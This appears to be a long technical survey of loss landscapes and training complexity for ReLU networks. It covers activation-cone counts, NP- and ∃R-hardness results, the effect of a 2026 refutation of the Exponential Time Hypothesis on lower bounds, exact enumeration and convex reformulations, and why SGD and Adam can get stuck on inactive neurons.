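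*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch, Englert and Lazić, May 2025) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on every parameter. It divides weight space into activation cones, each of which fixes which examples activate each neuron and the sign of each output weight. With n examples and d inputs, a single neuron has 4ΣC(n − 1, i) possible combinations of activation pattern and output sign, where i runs from 0 to d − 1 and C is the binomial coefficient. This gives 36 for the nine points, counting the bias as a second input. In general the number is at most of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ).

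Their theorem sets the width threshold at this number, up to a logarithmic factor. Above it, all but a small fraction of the non-empty cones contain a global minimum and no spurious minimum. The proof relies on the existence of a global minimum with at most n + 1 active neurons. A cone that includes the patterns of all these neurons contains a global minimum. A wide enough network with random patterns almost certainly includes them, much as a collector who buys enough random cards completes the set.

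For 1,000 examples and ten inputs, the theorem's threshold is about 10³⁰ neurons. An under-parameterised network has fewer than about n/(d + 1) neurons, so the theorem never applies to one. Karhadkar and colleagues' result without weight decay needed a width of only about n/d, or 100 neurons here. The required width is larger with weight decay because only the exact fits with the smallest weights come close to the global minimum, whereas without it every exact fit is a global minimum.

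For some data, a very large width is necessary. Boursier and colleagues proved that if the inputs are mutually perpendicular, no label is zero and the penalty is small enough, then at most a fraction m/2^(n/2) of the cones contain a global minimum. With 100 examples and a million neurons, this is less than one cone in a billion. However, there can be no more perpendicular inputs than input dimensions, so a linear map can fit such data. The result also concerns networks with more parameters than examples.

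Below the threshold, the evidence is experimental. Boursier and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs and labelled them with a ten-neuron teacher network. They sampled 100 cones for each of five data sets and used a convex solver to compute the lowest penalised loss in each cone. Few cones contained a global minimum, and up to about 10 per cent contained a spurious one. When the inputs were perpendicular, nearly every cone without a global minimum had a spurious one.

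With many more examples, however, the share of cones with spurious minima seemed to vanish even at widths below the threshold, which the paper calls the underparametrized regime. Boursier and colleagues suggest that this happens because a small teacher network produced the labels without noise, in which case the true threshold should be close to the teacher's number of parameters. They did not test noisy labels on the larger data sets, so the result may not hold for real data.

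Even a vanishing share of bad cones would not show that training succeeds. Below the threshold, most cones contain neither kind of minimum. The lowest point of such a cone lies on its border, and descent continues into the next cone. Many runs could still end in a few bad cones. The theorem also counts cones without regard to size, though sampling cones from random Gaussian weights gave similar results.

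### Whether training ends there

Gradient descent that starts on a plateau stays there, and Christof and Kowalczyk point out that their formulas make such starting points easy to construct. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) answers, for one class of problems, the separate question of whether training from ordinary random weights ends in a bad minimum.

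The networks studied have one input and m hidden neurons whose biases start at zero, the default in TensorFlow and Keras. Every neuron then bends at x = 0, so the network starts as one straight line to the left of zero and another to the right. For the network to bend anywhere else, training must move a neuron's bend past some data points. The output weights start smaller than the hidden ones and therefore learn faster. They soon fit the best line on each side, which leaves little gradient to move the bends.

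Holzmüller and Steinwart proved that for suitable data the bends never reach the nearest example, so the network remains two straight lines over the data throughout training. The proof requires a small step size, data bounded away from zero, and a best-fitting line on each side that passes almost exactly through the origin. The probability of this failure tends to one as the numbers of examples and neurons grow, provided the number of neurons grows more slowly. These networks are under-parameterised, so this is a case where under-parameterised training provably ends in bad minima. In one run with 300 examples and 16 neurons (49 parameters), all bends stayed within 0.2 of zero, while the nearest examples were at least 0.5 away.

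A data set of six points shows how much this can increase the loss. The targets are −1, 2 and −1 at x = −3, −2 and −1, and 1, −2 and 1 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The best line on each side is y = 0, which leaves a loss of 12, although six neurons can fit the points exactly. On this data set, the failure becomes more likely as the network gets wider.

This mechanism does not affect the nine-point example, because |x| is a straight line on each side of zero. The condition on the two best lines is also special, though adding three well-chosen points to a one-dimensional data set is enough to meet it. Holzmüller and Steinwart saw similar failures in experiments with SGD and with some higher-dimensional inputs. They suggest spreading the initial bends across the data and making the hidden layer learn faster.

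A single neuron without a bias can fail even more simply. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) considers two examples whose inputs point in partly opposite directions, with more weights than examples. If the neuron starts out active on one example and inactive on the other, fitting the active example turns the weight vector further away from the inactive one. The neuron therefore never fits the inactive example, and gradient descent converges to a local minimum that is not global.

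The size of the initial weights also affects which solution training reaches. Boursier and colleagues constructed data sets with as many examples as input dimensions on which small initial weights make all active neurons line up early in training. With high probability, the network then learns a function that a single neuron could compute, whatever the network's width. It fits the data almost exactly, but a combination of neurons pointing in different directions would achieve a lower penalised loss. In their experiments with 100 neurons, large initial weights led to the global minimum.

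## The cost of training a small network exactly

When gradient descent stops at a bad minimum, another method might still find the best weights. But complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any fast method can do this for every data set, even for networks with two or three neurons. Slow exact methods exist, and for very small networks they can prove that a training run has reached the global minimum.

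### Three threshold neurons

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each is a threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The NP-complete problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network output the correct label, 0 or 1, for every example in a given list.

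Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would yield one for all the others. Most experts expect that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. The conjecture was still open in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

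The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Set splitting starts from a list of three-element groups and asks whether one can colour every element red or blue so that no group has only one colour. The training set has one input per element and three kinds of example:

- the all-zero input, with label 1;
- for each element, the input with a single 1 at that element, with label 0;
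- for each group, the input with 1s at its three elements, with label 1.

Suppose first that the output neuron fires exactly when both hidden neurons do. Then both must fire on every example with label 1, and at least one must stay off on each example with label 0.

Any weights that fit the examples give a valid colouring, in which an element is red if the first hidden neuron is off on the input whose only 1 is at that element, and blue otherwise. Suppose a group were all red. Each of its three weights in the first neuron would be below the threshold t. Since the neuron fires on the all-zero input, t is at most 0, so the three weights would add up to less than 3t, which is at most t. The neuron would then be off on the group's input, contradicting that input's label of 1. The same argument with the second neuron shows that no group is all blue.

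Conversely, a valid colouring gives weights that fit the data. The first neuron has weight −1 on red elements, weight 3 on blue elements and threshold −½. The second has the same values with the colours exchanged.

The output neuron could also fire when at least one hidden neuron does. Three extra inputs and six extra examples rule this out. On the extra inputs, 000, 101 and 011 have label 1, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 have label 0. Under that rule, one hidden neuron would have to fire on two of the three examples with label 1 and on none with label 0. But any two examples with label 1 add up to the same vector as two with label 0 (for instance, 000 + 101 = 100 + 001), so no weighted sum can separate them.

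With e elements and g groups, the network has 2e + 11 parameters and the training set has e + g + 7 examples. The network therefore has fewer parameters than examples when there are more than e + 4 groups.

### ReLU neurons

Linear programming can find an exact fit for a single ReLU neuron, ReLU(w·x + b), in polynomial time if one exists. Each example with a positive target y gives the equation w·x + b = y, and each example with target 0 gives the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0. With more examples than parameters, there is usually no exact fit, and finding the best fit requires choosing the examples on which the neuron will be inactive, with many possible choices. Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman (2021) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that finding the best fit in this case is NP-hard. Dey, Wang and Xie proved it independently.

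Deciding whether a network with two ReLUs can fit a dataset exactly is NP-hard. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves this by a reduction from a problem about separating points with two planes, much like the one in Blum and Rivest's proof. It also shows that the two-ReLU problem can be solved in polynomial time if the input dimension is fixed.

Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training is NP-hard even with two inputs if the number of neurons can grow. This holds for both ReLU and threshold neurons. The networks that are hard to train must have fewer neurons than examples, because *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* gives a randomised polynomial-time method for networks with one ReLU per example.

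### When the best weights are not fractions

These problems seem to become even harder when the network has two outputs. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) cites a proof by Bertschinger and colleagues that training fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs is complete for the class ∃R, the existential theory of the reals.

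A problem belongs to ∃R if it can be converted in polynomial time into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. NP is part of ∃R because logical formulas can be converted this way. For example, "p or not q" becomes "p = 1 or q = 0". Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) explain in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that ∃R lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that ∃R is larger than NP, but most researchers think it is.

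The difficulty is that a solution may have no short description. The weights can be irrational, like the solutions of x² = 2. In the earlier example of the neuron (ux + v)² on three data points, the best v is √(4/3), so every fraction gives a higher loss.

This problem does not arise for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output. A ReLU neuron's output weight can be absorbed into its incoming weights up to a sign, so once we know which examples activate each neuron, training becomes a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which has a rational solution. With two outputs, each neuron has two output weights and only one can be absorbed, so the conditions contain products of unknown weights, as general polynomial equations do.

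Real computers store weights with finitely many bits, so Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, studied a version of the training problem in which each weight must be a fraction written with polynomially many bits. Under this restriction, training deep networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activations is NP-complete, and computing the loss or its exact gradient takes polynomial time.

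The problem has been proved #P-hard for activations that are polynomials of degree two or more. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, which experts believe is much harder than finding one. Even determining the sign of one gradient entry is probably infeasible in the worst case.

The trouble comes from repeated squaring. Squaring 3 forty times, as a chain of forty squaring neurons would, gives a number with about 1.7 trillion binary digits. Starting from 1 and multiplying by 3 in each of forty ReLU layers gives a number with only 64.

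The #P-hardness proof uses an unusual loss function that extracts one digit of a huge number, but Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a slightly weaker result for the ordinary hinge loss. Their proofs do not cover activations such as tanh. If the computer rounds each neuron's output to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, computing the loss and gradient takes polynomial time for any activation that is quick to compute.

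Training is also NP-hard when weights are restricted to a short list of allowed values. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) proved this even for a single example, one input and no nonlinearity, provided the hidden layer can be wide. That case is trivial when the weights are unrestricted.

### Lower bounds that lost their assumption

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods if P ≠ NP, but it does not determine how slow the best method must be. To derive specific lower bounds on running time, theorists make stronger assumptions, most commonly the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be satisfied. Under ETH, for some constant c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

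AI systems refuted ETH in October 2026. The method in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input, and a model at OpenAI independently found another method. Both companies produced proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH removes the reason for believing its consequences but does not make them false.

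The main bound for neural networks that depended on ETH concerns the number of inputs d. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier showed in 2022 that, under ETH, finding the best single ReLU for n examples takes on the order of n^(cd) steps for some constant c. This matched the known algorithms, so they seemed essentially optimal. They may still be, but nobody has proved it from an assumption that still stands. The same applies to a bound by Doron-Arad for networks whose weights come from a limited list, in which the exponent grows almost in proportion to the width.

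Goel and colleagues instead proved lower bounds on the time needed to come within ε of the best loss. For a single ReLU, this time grows exponentially in 1/ε². Some of their bounds assume Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT exactly in subexponential time would also distinguish these two cases, so if ETH is false, Gap-ETH is false too.

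Goel and colleagues also assume that approximating the densest subgraph of a given size takes exponential time. When a graph's edge count is proportional to its vertex count, this problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula of proportional size, so the new methods solve it in subexponential time too. For denser graphs, the formula is too large for this argument to work. Their NP-hardness results don't depend on any of these assumptions, so they still hold.

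A method that takes f(d)·n^c steps, with c independent of d, might be usable on large data sets if d is small. A problem is W[1]-hard in the parameter d if such a method for it would yield one for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, with k in place of d. The assumption that no such method exists for the graph problem is written FPT ≠ W[1]. Froese and Hertrich proved that deciding whether four ReLUs can fit the data exactly is W[1]-hard in d. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier had earlier proved the same for finding the best fit with one ReLU.

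These proofs are still valid. FPT ≠ W[1] remains open, but it has lost some support because ETH, now refuted, would have implied it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that a version of ETH is equivalent to the class M[1] containing problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. M[1] lies inside W[1], so the refutation makes every problem in M[1] fixed-parameter tractable but leaves the question open for W[1]. The paper, from November 2026, uses FPT ≠ W[1] as a basis for new bounds.

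W[1]-hardness is also weaker than the lost bound, because it would allow, for example, a method that takes n^√d steps. With d = 100 inputs, that is n¹⁰ steps, while the lost bound would require n raised to a constant multiple of 100.

| Result for ReLU networks | What it excludes | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness for one or two ReLUs, or for two inputs | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open, unaffected |
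| ∃R-completeness with two inputs and two outputs | Membership in NP | NP ≠ ∃R | Open, unaffected |
| W[1]-hardness in the number of inputs | f(d)·n^c steps | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, with less support |
| Time bound for the best single ReLU | Exponents that grow more slowly than d | ETH | Assumption false |
| Time bounds for an error of ε | Faster approximation | Gap-ETH or densest subgraph | Gap-ETH false, the other false at least for sparse graphs |

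The new 3-SAT methods do not make training faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow also points out that a problem benefits from the improvement only if translating it into 3-SAT adds few variables, which rules out Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem.

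### Trying every activation pattern

A loss surface with many local minima becomes simple once we know which examples activate each neuron. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) used this in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* to find the global minimum for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

1. Rescale each neuron so that its output weight is 1 or −1, and go through all combinations of signs.
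2. For each neuron, choose the set of examples on which it is active. Only sets that a hyperplane can separate from the remaining examples are possible.
3. With these choices fixed, the output on every example is a linear function of the incoming weights and biases. Minimise the squared loss subject to linear inequalities that keep each example on its chosen side. This is a convex quadratic program, which computers solve in polynomial time.
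4. Keep the best result over all choices. The global minimum has some activation pattern, so the search cannot miss it.

Fitting one neuron ReLU(wx + b) to the four points from the straight-line example, (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), involves eight possible patterns. Solving the program for each pattern gives the following lowest total losses.

| Examples on which the neuron is active | Lowest total loss |
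|---|---|
| All four | 1.80 |
| x = 1, 2 and 3 | 1.93 |
| x = 2 and 3 | 4.00 |
| x = 3 | 5.00 |
| Any of the other four patterns | At least 9 |

The global minimum is therefore 1.80, the loss of the best straight line. Gradient descent that starts near w = 2 and b = −3 stops at that point, where the loss is 4. There the neuron fits (2, 1) and (3, 3) exactly and is inactive on the other two examples, so the gradient is zero. The enumeration proves that a better setting exists, even though the minimum loss is not zero.

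The number of patterns limits the method. For n points in general position, a neuron with d inputs and no bias has 2ΣC(n − 1, i) patterns, where i runs from 0 to d − 1. This is half the previous section's count because that count included the sign of the output weight. With 100 points, there are 200 patterns for two inputs and about 3.8 trillion for ten. A bias counts as another input, so two inputs and a bias give 9,902 patterns.

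The network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and 13 parameters therefore requires about 1.3 trillion quadratic programs for 100 examples, after removing duplicates that differ only in the order of the neurons. At a million programs per second, this would take 15 days. With 1,000 examples it would take about 42,000 years, since the number of programs grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. With ten inputs, training just two neurons without biases on 100 examples would take hundreds of billions of years at the same speed.

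In the original argument, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee bounded the number of patterns by 2C(n, d). Brand and colleagues found that this bound is too low when there are few points, and that Arora and colleagues had not shown how to list the patterns efficiently when the points are in special positions. Two points in a plane, for example, can be split in four ways, but the formula gives two. Brand and colleagues describe each split by the separating plane with the widest margin, measured with a limit on the size of its coefficients. A small number of examples on the edge of the margin determine this plane, so trying all such small sets produces every possible split in roughly n^(cd) steps, for some constant c.

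The method also extends to deeper networks and to several outputs, provided each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. The first layer's activation pattern divides the examples into groups, with every example in a group activating the same neurons. Within each group, the input to a second-layer neuron is an affine function of the original input, so hyperplanes again describe the possible patterns. For a network of fixed size, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

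One can replace a neuron that feeds several others with copies that each feed one. The new network can compute everything the old one could, and the method trains it to its global minimum. With two outputs and one hidden layer, this copying splits the problem into two one-output networks, so Bertschinger and colleagues' hardness result depends on both outputs sharing the same neurons. According to Brand and colleagues, it is a major open question whether the original network, without copies, can be trained in polynomial time when its size is fixed.

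Sharing neurons also affects how hard linear networks are to train. One can compute the minimum of a fully connected linear network directly, but Brand and colleagues note that removing connections can make training as hard as any problem in ∃R. They give a polynomial-time method for sparse linear networks in which every input and every output can have its own separate block of neurons, with links between blocks that match the paths from inputs to outputs.

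### One convex program for all patterns

Enumeration solves a separate problem for every combination of patterns. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, put all patterns into a single convex problem. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained with weight decay of strength λ. These networks have no separate biases, though a constant input can replace the hidden-layer biases.

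1. A neuron with incoming weights u and output weight a contributes a·ReLU(u·x). Scaling u up and a down by the same factor does not change this, and the penalty λ(‖u‖² + a²) is smallest when ‖u‖ = |a|. It then equals 2λ‖v‖, where v = |a|u. Each neuron thus reduces to a vector v and a sign.
2. For a fixed activation pattern, the neuron outputs ±v·x on its active examples and zero on the others. This is linear in v as long as v satisfies the inequalities that define the pattern.
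3. Introduce two unknown vectors for every possible pattern, one for each sign. Minimise the squared loss of their combined output plus 2λ times the sum of their lengths, subject to the inequalities. This problem is convex, so it has no spurious minima.
4. Convert each non-zero vector back into a neuron.

Two vectors per pattern are enough because neurons with the same pattern and sign can be merged. The sum of their vectors has the same pattern and produces the same combined output on the data, and its length is at most the sum of their lengths.

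The program does not limit the number of neurons, so its solution is a trained network only if the hidden layer has room for all the non-zero vectors. A width of n + 1 always suffices, and the solution may need fewer. A narrower network still corresponds to a candidate solution with most vectors set to zero, so the program's optimum is a lower bound on the penalised loss at every width. If the solution uses no more neurons than the network has, the bound equals the network's global minimum.

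The nine points x = −4, …, 4 with targets |x| are an example of how far off the bound can be. Without biases there are only two patterns, one for positive x and one for negative x. With λ = 3, the best solution uses one neuron per side with slope 0.9, and its penalised total loss is 11.4. This is the exact minimum for any network with at least two neurons. A single neuron can fit only one side, and its best penalised loss is 35.7.

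The gap usually matters most for under-parameterised networks with little weight decay. Wide networks with biases can exactly fit any examples with distinct inputs, so the bound falls to zero as λ does. The best loss of a narrow network stays positive, and in the nine-point example it tends to 30 for a single neuron.

The size of the program depends on the number of patterns, not the width. For 100 points and two inputs, it has 800 unknowns and 40,000 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily. With ten inputs, it has about 77 trillion unknowns. For a fixed number of inputs, the size is polynomial in n. This is consistent with Froese and Hertrich's hardness result for two inputs, because a wide enough network is easier to train than a narrow one.

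### Hard cases and ordinary data

Because training a small network exactly is NP-hard, no one can prove, unless P = NP, that gradient descent or any other method reaches the global minimum in polynomial time for every small network and every data set. A guarantee therefore requires assumptions about the data, a wider network, a different loss or a very long training time.

These hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular data set may still be easy to train on. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a colouring puzzle, and measurements or images have no reason to resemble one. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn against reading their hard cases as a claim about typical gradients, and Doron-Arad makes a similar point about the restricted weights used in practice.

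Some restrictions on the data or the network also make the problem easier. If a single ReLU neuron produced the labels without noise, linear programming finds weights that fit them in polynomial time. Froese and Hertrich found that if the network has to compute a convex function, the exponent of n no longer grows with the number of inputs and neurons, although the rest of the running time does.

Most of these theorems also concern the exact minimum. In practice a loss slightly above it is usually good enough, and Doron-Arad notes that the real aim is a low loss on new data. But a tolerance proportional to the minimum does not make it easier to decide whether the loss can be zero, because a method guaranteed to come within a factor of ten of a zero minimum must find an exact fit. Only a fixed allowance ε avoids this, and the known lower bounds for that case are the ones that depend on Gap-ETH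 or the hardness of the densest subgraph problem.

Gradient descent can fail even on easy data, as Safran and Shamir's experiments with Gaussian inputs showed. Complexity theory cannot explain such failures, since it bounds what the best possible method can do on the worst data, while these experiments tested one method on a simple distribution.

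## Stochastic gradient descent and Adam on ReLU networks

General theorems guarantee that SGD on a ReLU network with any number of parameters converges to a stationary point, provided the step sizes shrink suitably and the weights stay bounded. A newer theorem shows that if the network cannot interpolate its data, SGD and Adam with ordinary random initialization almost always fail to reach the global minimum once the network is large.

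### Reaching a stationary point

The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, where no gradient exists. Theorists replace the gradient there with the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at points approaching the kink. For |w| at w = 0, this set contains every slope from −1 to 1. A point is Clarke critical if its subdifferential contains zero. For a smooth loss, the Clarke critical points are the stationary points.

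Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, proved that with probability one the loss values of SGD converge and every limit point of the weights is Clarke critical. They make four assumptions:

- the loss consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly;
- the noise in the gradients is zero on average, and its variance is bounded wherever the weights are;
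- the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum;
- the weights stay bounded during training.

The proof compares SGD with a continuous path.

1. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out, and the weights follow ever more closely a path that moves against the subgradients.
2. From any point that is not critical, the loss strictly falls along such a path. This can fail for pathological functions, and the assumption about smooth pieces excludes them.
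3. The loss values therefore converge. If the weights kept returning to a point that is not critical, each visit would lower the loss by a fixed amount, so the values could not converge.

ReLU networks meet the first assumption, as do networks built from most other common activations and losses. Random batches meet the second, except at the kinks, where software can compute the wrong slope. For example, ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w) equals w and has slope 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0 computes a slope of 0 at w = 0. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels later extended the convergence theory to the values that such software computes.

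The user chooses the step sizes. Steps of size 1/k qualify because their sum diverges and their squares sum to about 1.64, but a constant step size does not.

The assumption that can fail for a network is that its weights stay bounded during training. Davis and colleagues note that one can enforce this by confining the weights to a bounded region or by adding a penalty that grows fast enough. Ordinary weight decay may not, because it grows with the square of the weights, while the squared loss of a network with one hidden layer can grow with their fourth power.

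Even when all four assumptions hold, training can end at a point with high loss. For example, a single neuron ReLU(wx) trained on one example with x = 1 and target 1 has the loss (1 − max(w, 0))², which Davis and colleagues use as an example that earlier convergence theorems did not cover. The loss is zero at w = 1, but every w ≤ 0 is also a critical point, with a loss of 1. A run that starts at a negative w has zero gradient and never moves, so if the starting weight is drawn symmetrically around zero, half of all runs stay at a loss of 1 and still satisfy the theorem.

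The theorem also gives no convergence rate. For smooth losses, the standard bound on the expected size of the gradient shrinks like k^(−1/4) after k steps, so making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps.

### Avoiding saddles

A stationary point can also be a saddle. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero, provided the loss is twice differentiable, its gradient is β-Lipschitz, and the step size is below 1/β.

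1. Near a strict saddle, the points from which descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, because the direction of negative curvature pushes all other points away.
2. With a step size below 1/β, each update is invertible, and undoing it turns a set of zero volume into another set of zero volume.
3. A run that converges to the saddle must reach this surface after some number of steps. Its starting point therefore lies in one of countably many sets of zero volume, and their union has zero volume too.

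For the two-weight linear network discussed earlier, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the surface is the line w₂ = −w₁.

Neural networks violate several of the assumptions. A ReLU loss isn't twice differentiable, and even for smooth networks no bound β holds everywhere. Lee and colleagues extend their theorem from one saddle to all saddles only if there are countably many, but the saddles of a network form continuous families, for instance because rescaling a neuron's weights can leave the network's output unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed the need for isolated stationary points and for a bound β that holds everywhere. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) allows step sizes that change during training. Both still require a twice-differentiable loss.

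*Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) gives a counterpart for losses with kinks. "Generic" means that the result holds after adding almost any linear function, however small, to the loss. The loss of the single neuron above is not generic in this sense, because adding even a tiny slope would remove its plateau at w ≤ 0. The result also requires gradient noise in enough directions. On the plateau every example gives a gradient of zero, so random batches produce no noise there.

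Even if an optimizer avoids saddles, it may reach only a spurious local minimum. The smooth neuron (ux + v)² discussed earlier has one with positive curvature in every direction, and gradient descent converges to it from all nearby starting points.

### Missing the global minimum

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, consider ReLU networks of any depth with one output, the squared loss and random initial weights. All inputs lie in a fixed box, and no two training inputs are equal. If the probability that the minimum loss is positive tends to one as the network grows in width or depth, then so does the probability that training misses the global minimum. Missing it here means that the loss stays at least some positive amount above its infimum, even if training runs forever.

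The theorem covers plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam and six other optimisers. It holds for any batch sizes and step sizes, including negative step sizes, so tuning the step size cannot avoid the failure.

A positive minimum means that the network cannot interpolate the data. A growing network would eventually fit every example in a fixed data set, and the theorem would no longer apply. The number of examples must therefore grow fast enough to prevent an exact fit, as it does when the network stays under-parameterised.

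The theorem assumes distinct inputs because it concerns networks whose minimum loss is positive because they are too small. If the data contain the same input twice, with targets 0 and 1, no function fits both, and the minimum loss is positive for a network of any size. A wide network can still reach that minimum by outputting ½ for that input.

The theorem also does not assume that a global minimum exists. Whether one exists is an open question for deep ReLU networks, as Do and colleagues note. For some networks with a single input and one hidden layer, no global minimum exists and gradient methods provably diverge, which violates the boundedness assumption of Davis and colleagues.

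### Neurons that never switch on

The proof relies on neurons in the first hidden layer that are inactive from the start.

1. At initialisation, some of these neurons have a negative input for every point in the box, so they output zero on all the data.
2. The slope of the ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so the gradient with respect to such a neuron's incoming weights and bias is zero on every batch.
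3. Every optimiser in the theorem leaves a weight unchanged if all its gradients so far have been zero. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and with only zeros this gives no step. The data don't change either, so the neuron stays inactive forever.
4. If the minimum loss is positive, a network that could use these neurons would reach a lower loss than one that cannot.

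For the last step, Do and colleagues show that three neurons can change the output on one example and leave it unchanged on all others. Take again the four points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), whose best line 0.8x + 0.3 has a total squared error of 1.80. At x = 1 the line is 0.9 too low. The three neurons

3.6 ReLU(x − 0.75) + 18 ReLU(x − 1.5) − 21.6 ReLU(x − 1.375)

add up to 0.9 at x = 1 and to zero at x = 0, 2 and 3. Adding them to the line cuts the total error to 0.99. With several inputs, the same construction works along any direction in which the chosen example has a different position from all the others.

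In deeper networks, the three neurons can only change the second hidden layer's inputs. Do and colleagues therefore move these inputs for one example along a straight line between the inputs for two other examples. The output changes continuously along this line, so it takes every value between the outputs for those two examples, and training could reach a better one. Cases in which the network outputs a constant need a separate argument.

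### The calculation for one input

Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and a neuron's weight w and bias b are independent standard Gaussians. The neuron is inactive on the whole interval if wx + b is negative at both ends, which means b < 0 and w + b < 0. These conditions define two half-planes in the plane of w and b, which overlap in a 135-degree wedge. The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so the neuron is inactive on the whole interval with probability 135/360 = 3/8.

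With ten neurons, the probability that none is inactive is (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.9 per cent. Do and colleagues' proof needs three inactive neurons, but one is enough in a network with a single hidden layer, because adding a small multiple of a suitable ReLU function lowers the loss, as in Christof and Kowalczyk's argument against affine fits.

| Hidden neurons | Probability that none is inactive | Probability that fewer than three are inactive |
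|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.7% |

If a ten-neuron network of this kind cannot interpolate its data, SGD and Adam miss the global minimum in at least 99.1 per cent of runs. The theorem of Do and colleagues gives a weaker lower bound of 79 per cent.

A neuron is much less likely to be inactive on every possible input when the network has many inputs. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the probability is still about 28 per cent, but for images of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, it is below one in 10¹⁹⁰. The theorem still holds as the width tends to infinity, but it isn't useful for image networks of any realistic width. Real networks may have many more inactive neurons than the proof counts, because a neuron only has to be inactive on the training images to get stuck, and those fill very little of the box of possible inputs.

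Depth also causes failure in another way. If all weights and biases leading into one of the later hidden layers start out negative, that layer outputs zero for every input. The network then computes a constant, and no gradient reaches that layer or any before it. With two neurons per layer, a layer has six such parameters, which are all negative with probability 1/64. In a network with 100 hidden layers, this happens in at least one layer with probability of about 79 per cent. With ten neurons per layer, the probability for a single layer is about 10⁻³³, so this failure matters only for extremely narrow networks.

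### How much the loss suffers

Do and colleagues stress that their theorem does not mean that training fails. SGD may still reach a loss close to the best one, and they write that this must be the explanation if it succeeds in practice. Their theorem does not give the size of the gap between the loss SGD reaches and the best loss.

For one hidden layer, the argument with three neurons gives a lower bound on the gap between the final loss and the best loss. The largest squared error on any example is at least the average, and three inactive neurons could remove that largest error. So with n examples, a run with three inactive neurons ends at least a fraction 1/n above the best loss, which is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 examples. Each further group of three adds about as much. A network with 100 neurons and one input has 37 or 38 inactive neurons on average, enough for 12 groups, so with 1,000 examples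 its loss ends at least about 1.2 per cent above the best.

The true gap can be much larger. A network with 3/8 of its neurons permanently inactive trains as if it had only the other 5/8. If the target is a smooth, noise-free function of one input, the best squared error of a network with m neurons falls roughly as m⁻⁴, so losing 3/8 of the neurons multiplies it by about 1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6. If the labels are noisy, most of the loss comes from the noise, and the inactive neurons matter far less. Making the network 1.6 times as wide would on average make up for the inactive neurons. They do little harm in a network wide enough to interpolate, because the remaining neurons can fit the data without them.

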